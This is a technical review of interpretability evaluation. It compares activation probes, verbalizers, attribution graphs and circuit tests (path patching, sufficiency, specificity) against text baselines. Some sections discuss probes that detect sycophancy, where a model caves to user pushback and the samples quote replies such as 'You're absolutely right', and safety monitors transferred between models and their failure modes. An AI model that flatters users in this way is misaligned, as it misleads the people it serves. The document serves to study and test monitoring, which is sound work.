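These are average accuracies over the six categories. With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the baseline in two categories, athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), but significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes did worse than the baseline despite more lenient scoring. It produces one output for each layer of the verbalizer (32 in Llama), and an answer counts as correct if it appears in any of them.

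The tie between LIT and the baseline does not prove that LIT's verbalizer answered from the text. To test whether it could have, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its average accuracy was again 0.64, so the activations preserve enough of the text to explain LIT's overall score. Reconstructing the text from a single activation was less reliable and gave an average accuracy of about 0.3. That is below the 0.38 for Patchscopes, but Patchscopes drops to about 0.1 with only one source layer and one attempt.

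A better way to separate the explanations is to train the target model on facts that the verbalizer hasn't seen. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people and fine-tuned only the target model on them. In the first version, attributes such as nationality fitted the people's names, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the zero-shot baseline. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on the new biographies, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned, which suggests that it was guessing from the names.

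In a third version, the people's attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero on every question. This result is weaker evidence, because the verbalizer would have had to produce words it had never seen. The attributes may also have been hard to read from the activations. With a larger set of people and at most ten options per attribute, a linear probe trained on the activations had an average accuracy of only 0.25.

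Reversing the roles avoids most of these problems. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer and used a target model that had never seen them, so a faithful description of the target's activations should not contain them. The average scores over six attributes were:

| Which model knew the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

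Both methods scored about as well when the target knew nothing about the people, so a correct description is poor evidence of what the target knows. Some of the Patchscopes score is probably luck, since it again had many attempts at a question with few possible answers. The experiments mostly tested question answering, on models with about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues still consider verbalization promising, but they reject the use of these benchmarks as evidence that it works.

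### Probes against word counts

Text baselines are easier to apply to probes, because the probe and the text classifier predict the same label. Kazei counts a probe's score as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and the best text classifier, and reports the margin over the stronger of the two. The table applies the same subtraction to the sycophancy results from *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) and the toxicity and sentiment results from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026). All scores are AUC, and every text classifier uses TF-IDF.

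| Label | Model | Text | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Factual sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Toxicity | Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Toxicity | Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

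Sycophancy here means giving in to a user who pushes back. In the factual version, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user insists. In the opinion version, the user defends a strong opinion. Baez and colleagues let the model write the next reply and had GPT-5 label it as sycophantic or not. They trained the probe on the activation at the end of that reply, when the text already contains the behaviour the probe has to recognise.

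The replies also make sycophancy easy to recognise, and a word counter would need little more than their opening phrases to detect it. Before training, GPT-5-mini trimmed each reply to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in. In the published examples from Gemma, the sycophantic replies begin "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back", while both non-sycophantic ones begin "Okay, I understand you disagree".

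The smallest margins could also be noise. Each test set had about 50 examples per class, so an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03 in a single trial. Averaging over five trials reduces the error, but a margin of 0.01 or 0.02 is still weak evidence that the probe found anything beyond the wording. The margin of 0.08 for opinion sycophancy in Llama is stronger evidence.

Baez and colleagues mainly claim that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in nearly the same way, while Llama keeps them more separate. They base this partly on training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other. The transferred probes scored 0.91 and 0.87 in Gemma, but only 0.61 and 0.70 in Llama. The text baseline was trained and tested on the same kind each time, so it can't show whether wording explains this difference. Transferring a TF-IDF classifier in the same way would take minutes, and it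 would show the same pattern if Gemma uses the same stock phrases for both kinds and Llama doesn't.

They also steered each model by adding a vector to its activations while it generated text. The vector was the average difference between activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. In Gemma, a vector from one kind of sycophancy changed the rate of the other by up to 64 or 82 percentage points, about as much as a vector from the same kind. In Llama, a vector from the other kind changed the rate by at most 11 or 19 points, compared with 22 and 59 for a vector from the same kind. A text classifier cannot account for these changes in the model's output, but the vector may still work mainly by making Gemma open with "You're right".

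### Toxicity, sentiment and emotion

Lee and Kondor wanted to move safety monitors from one model to another without labelling new data. They trained linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, then ran Qwen and a second model on the same unlabelled texts. From the paired activations they learned a linear map that translates the second model's activations into the directions the probes use. The toxicity and sentiment scores in the table come from these transferred probes. (The original probes scored 0.976 and 0.975 in Qwen 2.5 7B.)

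A text classifier is a demanding baseline for this claim because it uses only the text, so it transfers to any model with its scores unchanged. For toxicity, the transferred probe in Mistral was only 0.02 better than word counts, although it required running two models on thousands of texts. For sentiment, it was 0.14 better, so it was clearly using more than a list of positive and negative words.

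Lee and Kondor also included a control with random weights. When the second model was an untrained copy of Qwen, the transferred toxicity probe scored 0.58 and the sentiment probe 0.51. Mistral's 0.93 on toxicity is far above 0.58 but only 0.03 above the 0.90 from word counts. A random network can be a much weaker baseline than the text, so the two controls aren't interchangeable.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) lets readers see where a gain over text arises. The task is to recognise which of ten emotions a short description expresses.

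| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Token embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Activations at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The token embeddings, the model's input before any layer has processed it, contain little more than which words are present, and a probe on them does as well as TF-IDF. By layer 11, accuracy is nine points higher, so the layers in between probably make the emotion easier to extract. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, because a probe trained on only 80 examples per emotion instead of 320 still reached 58.7%, more than TF-IDF achieved on the same test set.

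### When the text baseline is a large language model

TF-IDF can miss much that a reader would easily see. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used language models as text baselines instead. Their probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, most of them written by people.

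The probes beat several text classifiers, including a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, but lost to prompted Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to judge a conversation therefore worked better than probing its activations.

This does little to weaken the paper's claim. McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes conversation by what its text indicates, and GPT-4o assigned the labels by reading that text, so a capable language model given the same text ought to do well. They argue for probes because probes save computation. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, and the probes do about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation.

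The training data would complicate a comparison with simpler text classifiers. GPT-4o's first synthetic conversations relied too much on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to remove samples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial". This filtering makes it harder for a probe to learn a shortcut, but it would also give a TF-IDF classifier less to learn from, even if the same words are useful in the test conversations.

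They also found that averaging a probe's score with a language model's on the cases where the probe was least certain worked better than using either alone. They take this as a sign that the two use complementary information, but averaging two imperfect text classifiers often helps as well, simply because their errors partly cancel. Combining two text classifiers of similar quality would be a useful comparison.

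Tsatsos instead controls for wording in the test prompts. The best text classifier scores 0.728 on XSTest, which leaves a probe far more room to improve than the 0.97 for factual sycophancy in Gemma. Tsatsos also trains the same kind of classifier on both inputs and tests character count as a separate baseline. The character-count baseline takes almost no effort to run and would have been useful in the next case.

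### Reasoning errors in attribution graphs

The closest parallel to patch-effect graphs is the work of Zhao and colleagues, who classify the steps in a model's written reasoning as correct or incorrect. They replace each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using few active features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, with at most 128 active per token. They then build an attribution graph for each reasoning step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, and its edges estimate how strongly one node influences another. The classifier receives summary statistics of this graph.

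They used three datasets: Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Input | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph features, gradient boosting | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| Graph features, logistic regression | 76.4 | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| Best score computed from output logits | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
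| Hidden states, small neural network | 53.63 | 54.41 | 56.02 |
| Hidden states, logistic regression | 52.91 | 54.22 | 55.86 |

Unlike the patch-effect graphs, these graph features clearly beat the raw activations. The type of classifier isn't the reason, because logistic regression scores 89.5 on the graph features for arithmetic and 54.22 on the hidden states. The hidden-state probes are a rather weak baseline, however. They receive the average activation over all tokens in a step, which may blur a mistake in a single number. (A probe on the last token did slightly worse.)

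Errors are also too rare here for a high AUC to make the classifier practical. The arithmetic test set has about 31,000 steps, and roughly 370 are wrong. Catching 95% of the errors would mean also flagging about 11,400 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker.

#### The missing text baseline

None of their baselines is a classifier trained on the text of the steps. The closest are the hidden-state probes for Boolean expressions and GSM8K. According to the appendix, the best layer for these probes was the token embeddings, so they received little more than the average embedding of the words in the step. They scored between 53 and 56, which suggests that word choice within a step reveals little about whether the step is correct, at least on those two datasets.

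The result could still reflect the length or difficulty of the expressions. Llama solves 94.83% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten, so a classifier could do better than chance by counting operators. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by comparing methods separately on expressions with five, seven and ten operators, and the graph features still outperform the other methods. Within each group, a text classifier could still use the size of the numbers, the operation and the position of the step.

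Length may even enter the graph features directly, because one of them is the total number of active transcoder features. Each additional token can add up to 4,096 to this total, with up to 128 active features in each of 32 layers. If the total covers all token positions, as it appears to, it largely tracks the number of tokens in the text. On GSM8K, the paper singles it out as one of five highly predictive features and interprets it as part of a structural fingerprint of errors. To assess that interpretation, one would need to know how well token count and step number predict errors on their own.

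Zhao and colleagues made the result more convincing by also building each graph at the last token before the step began, when the model had not yet written the mistake. The AUC was still 85.95 for arithmetic, and for GSM8K it was 70.32, slightly higher than with the usual graphs. The wording of the step can't explain these scores, but the problem and the earlier steps could, so the matching text baseline would receive everything written up to that point.

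#### How much of the score comes from the edges

The graph features fall into three groups, and Zhao and colleagues removed one at a time for the arithmetic task.

| Features removed | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | – |
| Topology (density, centrality, path lengths) | 90.89 | 1.58 |
| Global statistics (node counts, output probability and entropy) | 89.62 | 2.85 |
| Node statistics (activation and influence) | 88.31 | 4.16 |

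Removing the features that describe the shape of the graph lowers the score the least, by 1.58 points. The graph may contribute more than that, because each node's influence score is also computed from it. Removing one group of features at a time also tends to understate how useful each group is, since overlapping features can carry the same information. The missing comparison is a classifier that receives only the activations of the transcoder features at the same token, without influence scores or edges. If it also scored around 90, the result would be due to the transcoders rather than the graph.

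#### Transfer and interventions

The classifier did not transfer well between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the 62.55 of an energy score computed from the logits without any training. A classifier trained on GSM8K scored 55.11 on arithmetic and 45.77 on Boolean expressions, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different kinds of error in the graph. That may be right, but a classifier that had learned superficial properties of one dataset would also fail on another. Training on all three datasets together restored most of the accuracy, which fits both explanations.

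The causal evidence consists of two corrected examples. When the model evaluated (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), it added 5 and 9 and then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. Setting this feature to zero made the model add 7 to 14 first and reach the correct answer, 147. In the other example, the model evaluated (−(5 + (4 × 9))) as −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature changed the answer to the correct −41.

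Both interventions show that a single feature can change the next step. They are weaker evidence about the structural fingerprint, since neither changed the graph's density or path lengths. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the output, so setting it to zero may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory and do not report how often such corrections fail, or what happens when they suppress an equally active feature chosen at random.

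### Structured features that beat raw activations

Lee and Kondor report another case in which structured features did better than raw activations, and the reason is clearer here. The task is to decide whether a subject and a verb agree in number. If singular is coded as +1 and plural as −1, the product of the two codes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, but no weighted sum of the codes can separate the two cases.

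They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. Applying these probes to the subject and the verb gives 60 scores per pair. They then trained several classifiers on the scores from Pythia 410M, a small language model:

| Classifier on the 60 scores | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.755 |
| All products of two scores | 0.872 |
| One product of two weighted sums, plus linear terms | 0.955 |

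Classifiers trained on the full hidden states, including one that could multiply the subject's activations by the verb's, did 20 to 32 percentage points worse than the single product across the models tested. The single product did better because it had fewer weights to learn. It multiplies weighted sums and needs fewer than 200 weights, while multiplying every entry of one 1,024-number activation by every entry of another needs over a million.

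But the comparison gave the structured features an advantage. The 30 probes had been trained on labelled examples of singular and plural words, while the raw classifiers had to learn the distinction from the agreement labels alone. A fairer raw baseline would also receive the singular/plural labels.

The result also doesn't show whether Pythia checks agreement. To avoid shortcuts, Lee and Kondor always took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so the model never processed the pair together, and the classifier did the comparing. This doesn't undermine their own claim, which is about the kind of classifier such a task requires, but it would invalidate a claim that they had found an agreement circuit.

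Lee and Kondor's method for transferring monitors also offers a structured alternative to raw activations. It aligns only the directions used by an existing set of probes, rather than the full hidden states of two models. On privacy violations, a concept outside that set, it scored 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 0.95 for full alignment. They argue that the lower accuracy is useful because it warns the user that the probes do not cover the concept.

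They rightly measure this benefit separately from accuracy, and anyone claiming that patch-effect graphs are easier to audit would have to do the same. Their measure is less convincing. They count a "silent failure" when a concept lies almost entirely outside the probes' directions but the fully aligned monitor still scores at least 0.75 in all three target models. This happened for 5 of 21 concepts with the largest set of probes. But a monitor with such scores has not obviously failed. They would need to show that the warning flags monitors that turn out to work badly.

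### What the surviving results have in common

Probes on activations outperform word counts for sentiment, emotion and opinion sycophancy in Llama, so the activations make these labels easier to extract. Claiming more than this would be risky, because a large enough text classifier outperformed the probes on high-stakes conversations.

Labels that depend on a particular model, such as Kazei's refusals, are harder to predict from text. The reversed experiment by Li and colleagues was informative for the same reason. They suggest going further by collecting inputs to which two models respond differently.

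For refusals, one could fine-tune two versions of the same model and keep 200 prompts, 100 that only version A refuses and 100 that only version B refuses. Each prompt then appears twice, once with each version's activations, and the two copies have opposite labels. A classifier given only the prompt must label both copies the same, so it gets exactly 200 of the 400 examples right. The version's name alone doesn't help either, since each version refuses half of the prompts. But a classifier given both the prompt and the version's name could learn, for example, that A refuses medical questions and B refuses legal ones, so the baseline should receive both.

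A different explanation applies to the successful comparisons with raw activations, where the structured features drew on data that the raw baseline did not have. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, and Lee and Kondor trained their grammatical probes on labelled words. Patch-effect graphs, however, draw only on the table of patch effects.

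## Testing a circuit by intervention

A patch effect is causal evidence about a single node, because the researcher changes that node and measures the change in the output. An edge between two nodes in a co-influence graph is weaker evidence, because nobody has changed one node and measured the other. The edge is still weaker evidence even if a classifier trained on the edges beats both baselines on a well-balanced task.

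Suppose three prompt pairs have gaps of 2, 4 and 6 logits between the clean and corrupted runs. Node u always restores 40% of the gap and node v always restores 30%, and neither influences the other. The effects of u are then 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 logits, and those of v are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The two sets of effects have a correlation of 1, so the graph joins u and v with the strongest possible edge. In a second slice where all prompt pairs have about the same gap, the effects would vary only because of noise, and the edge would probably disappear. A classifier could then use the edge to tell the slices apart, although the edge reflects only that the corruption in the first slice disrupts some prompts more than others.

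### Patching two nodes together

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore define a third type of graph, whose edges come from interventions. Paired patching inserts the clean values of both u and v into the same corrupted run:

E_uv = O(corrupted run with u and v patched) − O(corrupted run)

The direct-influence weight of the edge from u to v is the average of E_uv − E_u over the prompt pairs. The two researchers interpret a large positive weight as mediation, meaning that part of u's effect on the output passes through v, but the weight is zero in the simplest case of mediation.

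Suppose u determines v and v determines the output in a chain. The target logit is 11 in the corrupted run and 15 in the clean run. Patching u makes the model compute the clean value of v, which raises the logit to 15, so E_u is 4. Patching v as well changes nothing, because v already has its clean value. E_uv is therefore also 4 and the weight is 0, even though all of u's effect passes through v.

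The table compares this chain with four other arrangements. The total gap is always 4 logits, and the last column shows how much of the gap u restores through v.

| Arrangement (invented) | E_u | E_v | E_uv | E_uv − E_u | E_uv − E_v | Effect through v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: u determines v, v determines the output | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two sources: u supplies a quarter of the change in v | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
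| Parallel: u and v act on the output separately | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Inert: u has no effect, v determines the output | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant: either u or v is enough on its own | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight belongs to the pair in which u does nothing at all. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the output responds linearly, with d logits for each unit of v. Let Δ be the full difference in v between the clean and corrupted runs, a the part of it that patching u restores, and c the effect of u that bypasses v. Then E_u = c + d·a and E_uv = c + d·Δ, so

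E_uv − E_u = d · (Δ − a)

The weight measures what v contributes beyond the part that u has already restored. If d is positive, a stronger influence of u on v makes the weight smaller.

The subtraction E_u + E_v − E_uv works better. It equals d·a, the effect that passes through v, and gives the right answer in the first four rows, but in the last row it gives 4 instead of 0. The chain and the redundant pair have the same values of E_u, E_v and E_uv, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can distinguish them.

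### Patching a path

Path patching can, because it restores u's influence on v without restoring u anywhere else. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the IOI circuit. In the notation used here, where clean values go into a corrupted run, the steps are:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store their activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt with the clean value of u, hold the other attention heads at their corrupted values, and record the value that v takes.
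3. Run the corrupted prompt again, insert only the recorded value of v, and compute everything after v afresh.
4. Subtract the score of the ordinary corrupted run.

In the chain, v takes its clean value in step 2, and step 3 restores all 4 logits. In the redundant pair, v keeps its corrupted value because u does not affect it, so the result is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda give another pair of structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, A affects C through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B reads A's output and amplifies or dampens its effect.

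Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, inserting values from prompts with three unrelated names into runs on ordinary IOI prompts. They started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits, among them three that copy a name to the output. They then tested which earlier heads influence where those three attend. Patching the paths from four middle-layer heads to the inputs that set this attention made the three heads attend more to the repeated name and less to the correct one, which is the kind of evidence needed to support an edge in a causal graph.

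Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from single paths to whole hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a list of the paths that matter. They rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers and skip connections has four paths, for example, because a signal can go through both layers, either one, or neither. The listed paths receive the original prompt and all others receive a different one. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same. Their score is

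proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the listed paths intact) / (average change with no path intact)

One of their tests concerns induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head attends to the token marked "N" and copies it. These paths accounted for only 28.2% of the behaviour of the induction heads in a two-layer model. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore include the right heads but omit much of how they work together.

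The score can mislead when a model is nearly always right and very confident. Replacing the whole prompt then causes such a large loss that even a poor hypothesis appears to explain almost everything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using a different denominator in that case, such as the loss of a uniform guess.

### The screened test of selected edges

Computing direct-influence weights for all 7,140 node pairs in GPT-2 small would take 714,000 paired runs for 100 prompt pairs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore limited paired patching to the four groups of 50 edges from the earlier comparison of activation influence. They used the surface-balanced IOI pair and also measured how the edges affect the output.

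| Edges | Activation influence | Significant edges | Output-level score M | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 | 0.068 ± 0.146 |
| Top partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 ± 0.178 | −0.213 ± 0.375 |
| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 ± 0.716 | 0.052 ± 0.303 |
| Low-ranked co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 ± 0.454 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

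Patching u changes the activation at v much more strongly in the selected edges than in the random ones, which is evidence that a strong correlation makes an influence more likely. However, more than half of the random edges also had a significant influence after correction for multiple tests, so it is common for one node to influence another in this model. In the smaller check, all ten edges were significant, but there were no random edges for comparison.

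An influence on v's activation may not affect the output, and the results for the output no longer favour the selected edges. The score M is higher for random and low-ranked edges than for either selected group, but the differences are well within the noise. If the standard deviations describe variation between edges, the random group's average has a standard error of 0.10, which is more than the difference between it and either selected group's average. Necessity doesn't separate the groups as expected either, and its average is clearly negative for partial-correlation edges. The paper gives no formula for necessity, so a negative value is hard to interpret.

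M is also hard to interpret as a measure of mediation, which is how the two researchers describe it. They define it as R({u,v}) − R({v}). If R is the restored output, M is E_uv − E_v, whereas the edge weight uses a different subtraction. In the table of invented arrangements, M is positive only when u has a route to the output that bypasses v. A score near zero is consistent with full mediation, but also with u having no effect.

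For some edges, the architecture makes M exactly zero whatever GPT-2 has learned. This happens, for example, if u and v are both at the final token, with u at layer 9 and v at layer 11. Nothing comes after the final token, so u can affect the output only through later layers at the same position, and patching v overwrites everything that patching u changed there. E_uv therefore equals E_v, which makes M zero. The direct-influence weight becomes E_v − E_u, the amount by which the patch effect grows between the two layers. If most of the 50 top co-influence edges also join late layers at the final token, like the top edges in the smaller check, this would explain why their M scores are so close to zero and vary so little.

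A more informative test would replace M with the result of path patching and leave out pairs whose result the architecture already determines. It would also use attention heads as nodes, because the residual stream at one position mixes the outputs of all earlier components that write there.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Even if every edge passed such a test, the edges might not form a circuit, because a claim about a circuit concerns the whole set of components. Researchers usually test whether the set is sufficient, meaning that it can reproduce the behaviour on its own, and whether it is necessary, meaning that removing it harms the behaviour.

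Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run is a weak test of sufficiency. In the earlier example, component C needs the right input from both A and B. Restoring C alone brings back the behaviour because its clean value already includes the results of A and B, so the test misses these two essential components. By this test, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer would be a complete circuit for any task.

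The stricter test keeps the circuit intact and ablates everything else, which means replacing the other activations with values that contain no information about the task. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average value of their input, so they used averages instead. In every IOI prompt, one name appears twice, so an average over IOI prompts would still indicate that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and computed a separate average for each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed the same.

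With all other attention heads ablated in this way, their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2's average logit difference. This is strong evidence of sufficiency, but it has limits:

- The test left all the MLPs in place. GPT-2 could usually do the task without any single MLP after the first, but not without all of them.
- The 87% compares two averages, so prompts on which the circuit does too well can cancel out prompts on which it does badly.
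- A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, was at least as good. Its average differed from the full model's by 0.1 logits, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

Tests of necessity can underestimate a component's role because other components can compensate when it is removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This result alone would make the name-copying heads look almost irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda mention other work in which backups replaced about 70% of a missing component's contribution, so ablation would usually still have a visible effect.

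### Completeness and minimality

Because of these backups, Wang and colleagues added two further criteria. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit and K for a set of components to remove. (M is no longer the score from the screened test.) The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K inside the circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A researcher who has found the first will see perfect sufficiency. Removing that circuit from both C and M then leaves C with nothing, while the model still solves the task with the second. The difference is large, which exposes the missing half.

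With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Random sets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences for the full IOI circuit, while the smaller circuit failed with the same kinds of sets. But for the full circuit, a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference found sets with a difference of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original logit difference. So the full circuit is more complete than the smaller one but still fails the hardest test, which random sets alone would not have shown.

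Minimality requires that a circuit have no unnecessary components. Removing any component should noticeably affect the circuit, at least once some other components that could replace it are gone. For each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set of other components to remove first, so that then removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and they chose the set separately for each head.

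They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated and choosing the other, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to prompts whose answer is Mary. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They point out that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

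### Comparison with random circuits

A figure such as 87% is easier to judge with a reference point. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance, and both passed the three strict tests. The other four were the IOI circuit, a greater-than circuit (also in GPT-2 small), and two circuits in toy transformers, one for induction and one for completing Python docstrings.

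The strict tests work as follows.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the model's remaining performance should have no statistical relationship with its original performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers had added to it.

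| Result | IOI | Greater-than | Induction | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | 24% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Independence, p-value | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.669 | 0.01 |
| Minimal | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Removal hurts more than removing a random circuit from the rest of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removal hurts more than removing a random circuit from the whole model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

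None of the four is equivalent to its model. The IOI circuit comes closest, but it still does worse than GPT-2 on about three quarters of the prompts, which an average of 87% doesn't reveal. Only the induction circuit passes the independence test. A pass here means only that the test found no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one. As for minimality, they could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit with little effect on how closely the circuits matched the model. (Their account of the Python circuit is inconsistent. The main results count it as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly more than the random ones.)

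Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched GPT-2 significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This shows that the circuits contain important edges, but not that they are small. If a task needs 20 specific edges, a random 90% of the model's edges includes all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A circuit with all 20 would therefore beat most of these random circuits, even if it also had many useless edges.

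The other flexible test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. All four circuits pass when the random circuits come from the rest of the model. In a variation with larger random circuits, Shi and colleagues found that for IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its value from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit, the opposite of what one would expect. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros instead, and they conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

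### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit could pass all these tests and still matter equally for every other task. A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than others. Li and Subramani measured this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3 4B). Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

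Patching every component separately would have taken too much computation, so they used two approximations. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output score, averaged over several points between the two inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total contribution from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

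To allow for general damage, they also ablated a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If accuracy is 100% originally, 80% after ablating the control set, and 20% after ablating the circuit, necessity is 0.6. To measure specificity, they took the drop in accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average drop on that task after ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with single MLP neurons instead of whole components.

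| Circuit units | Method | Reuse across examples (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the model seems to use much the same circuit for every example of a task, but ablating that circuit harms the task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models have gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits, by contrast, are fairly specific to a task but have little in common from one example to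 the next.

The ablation method doesn't explain the contrast. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. (The choice between EAP-IG and RelP matters more, since the two often select different components for the same task.)

The size of the units explains much of it. Llama 3.2 3B has only 28 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuits for addition contain nearly all of them. The circuits of the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Circuits for different tasks then have to overlap, and removing nearly every MLP block could damage any task so badly that there is no gap left to measure. The neuron circuits are far smaller. In Gemma 2 2B they contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total, so circuits for different tasks can differ more.

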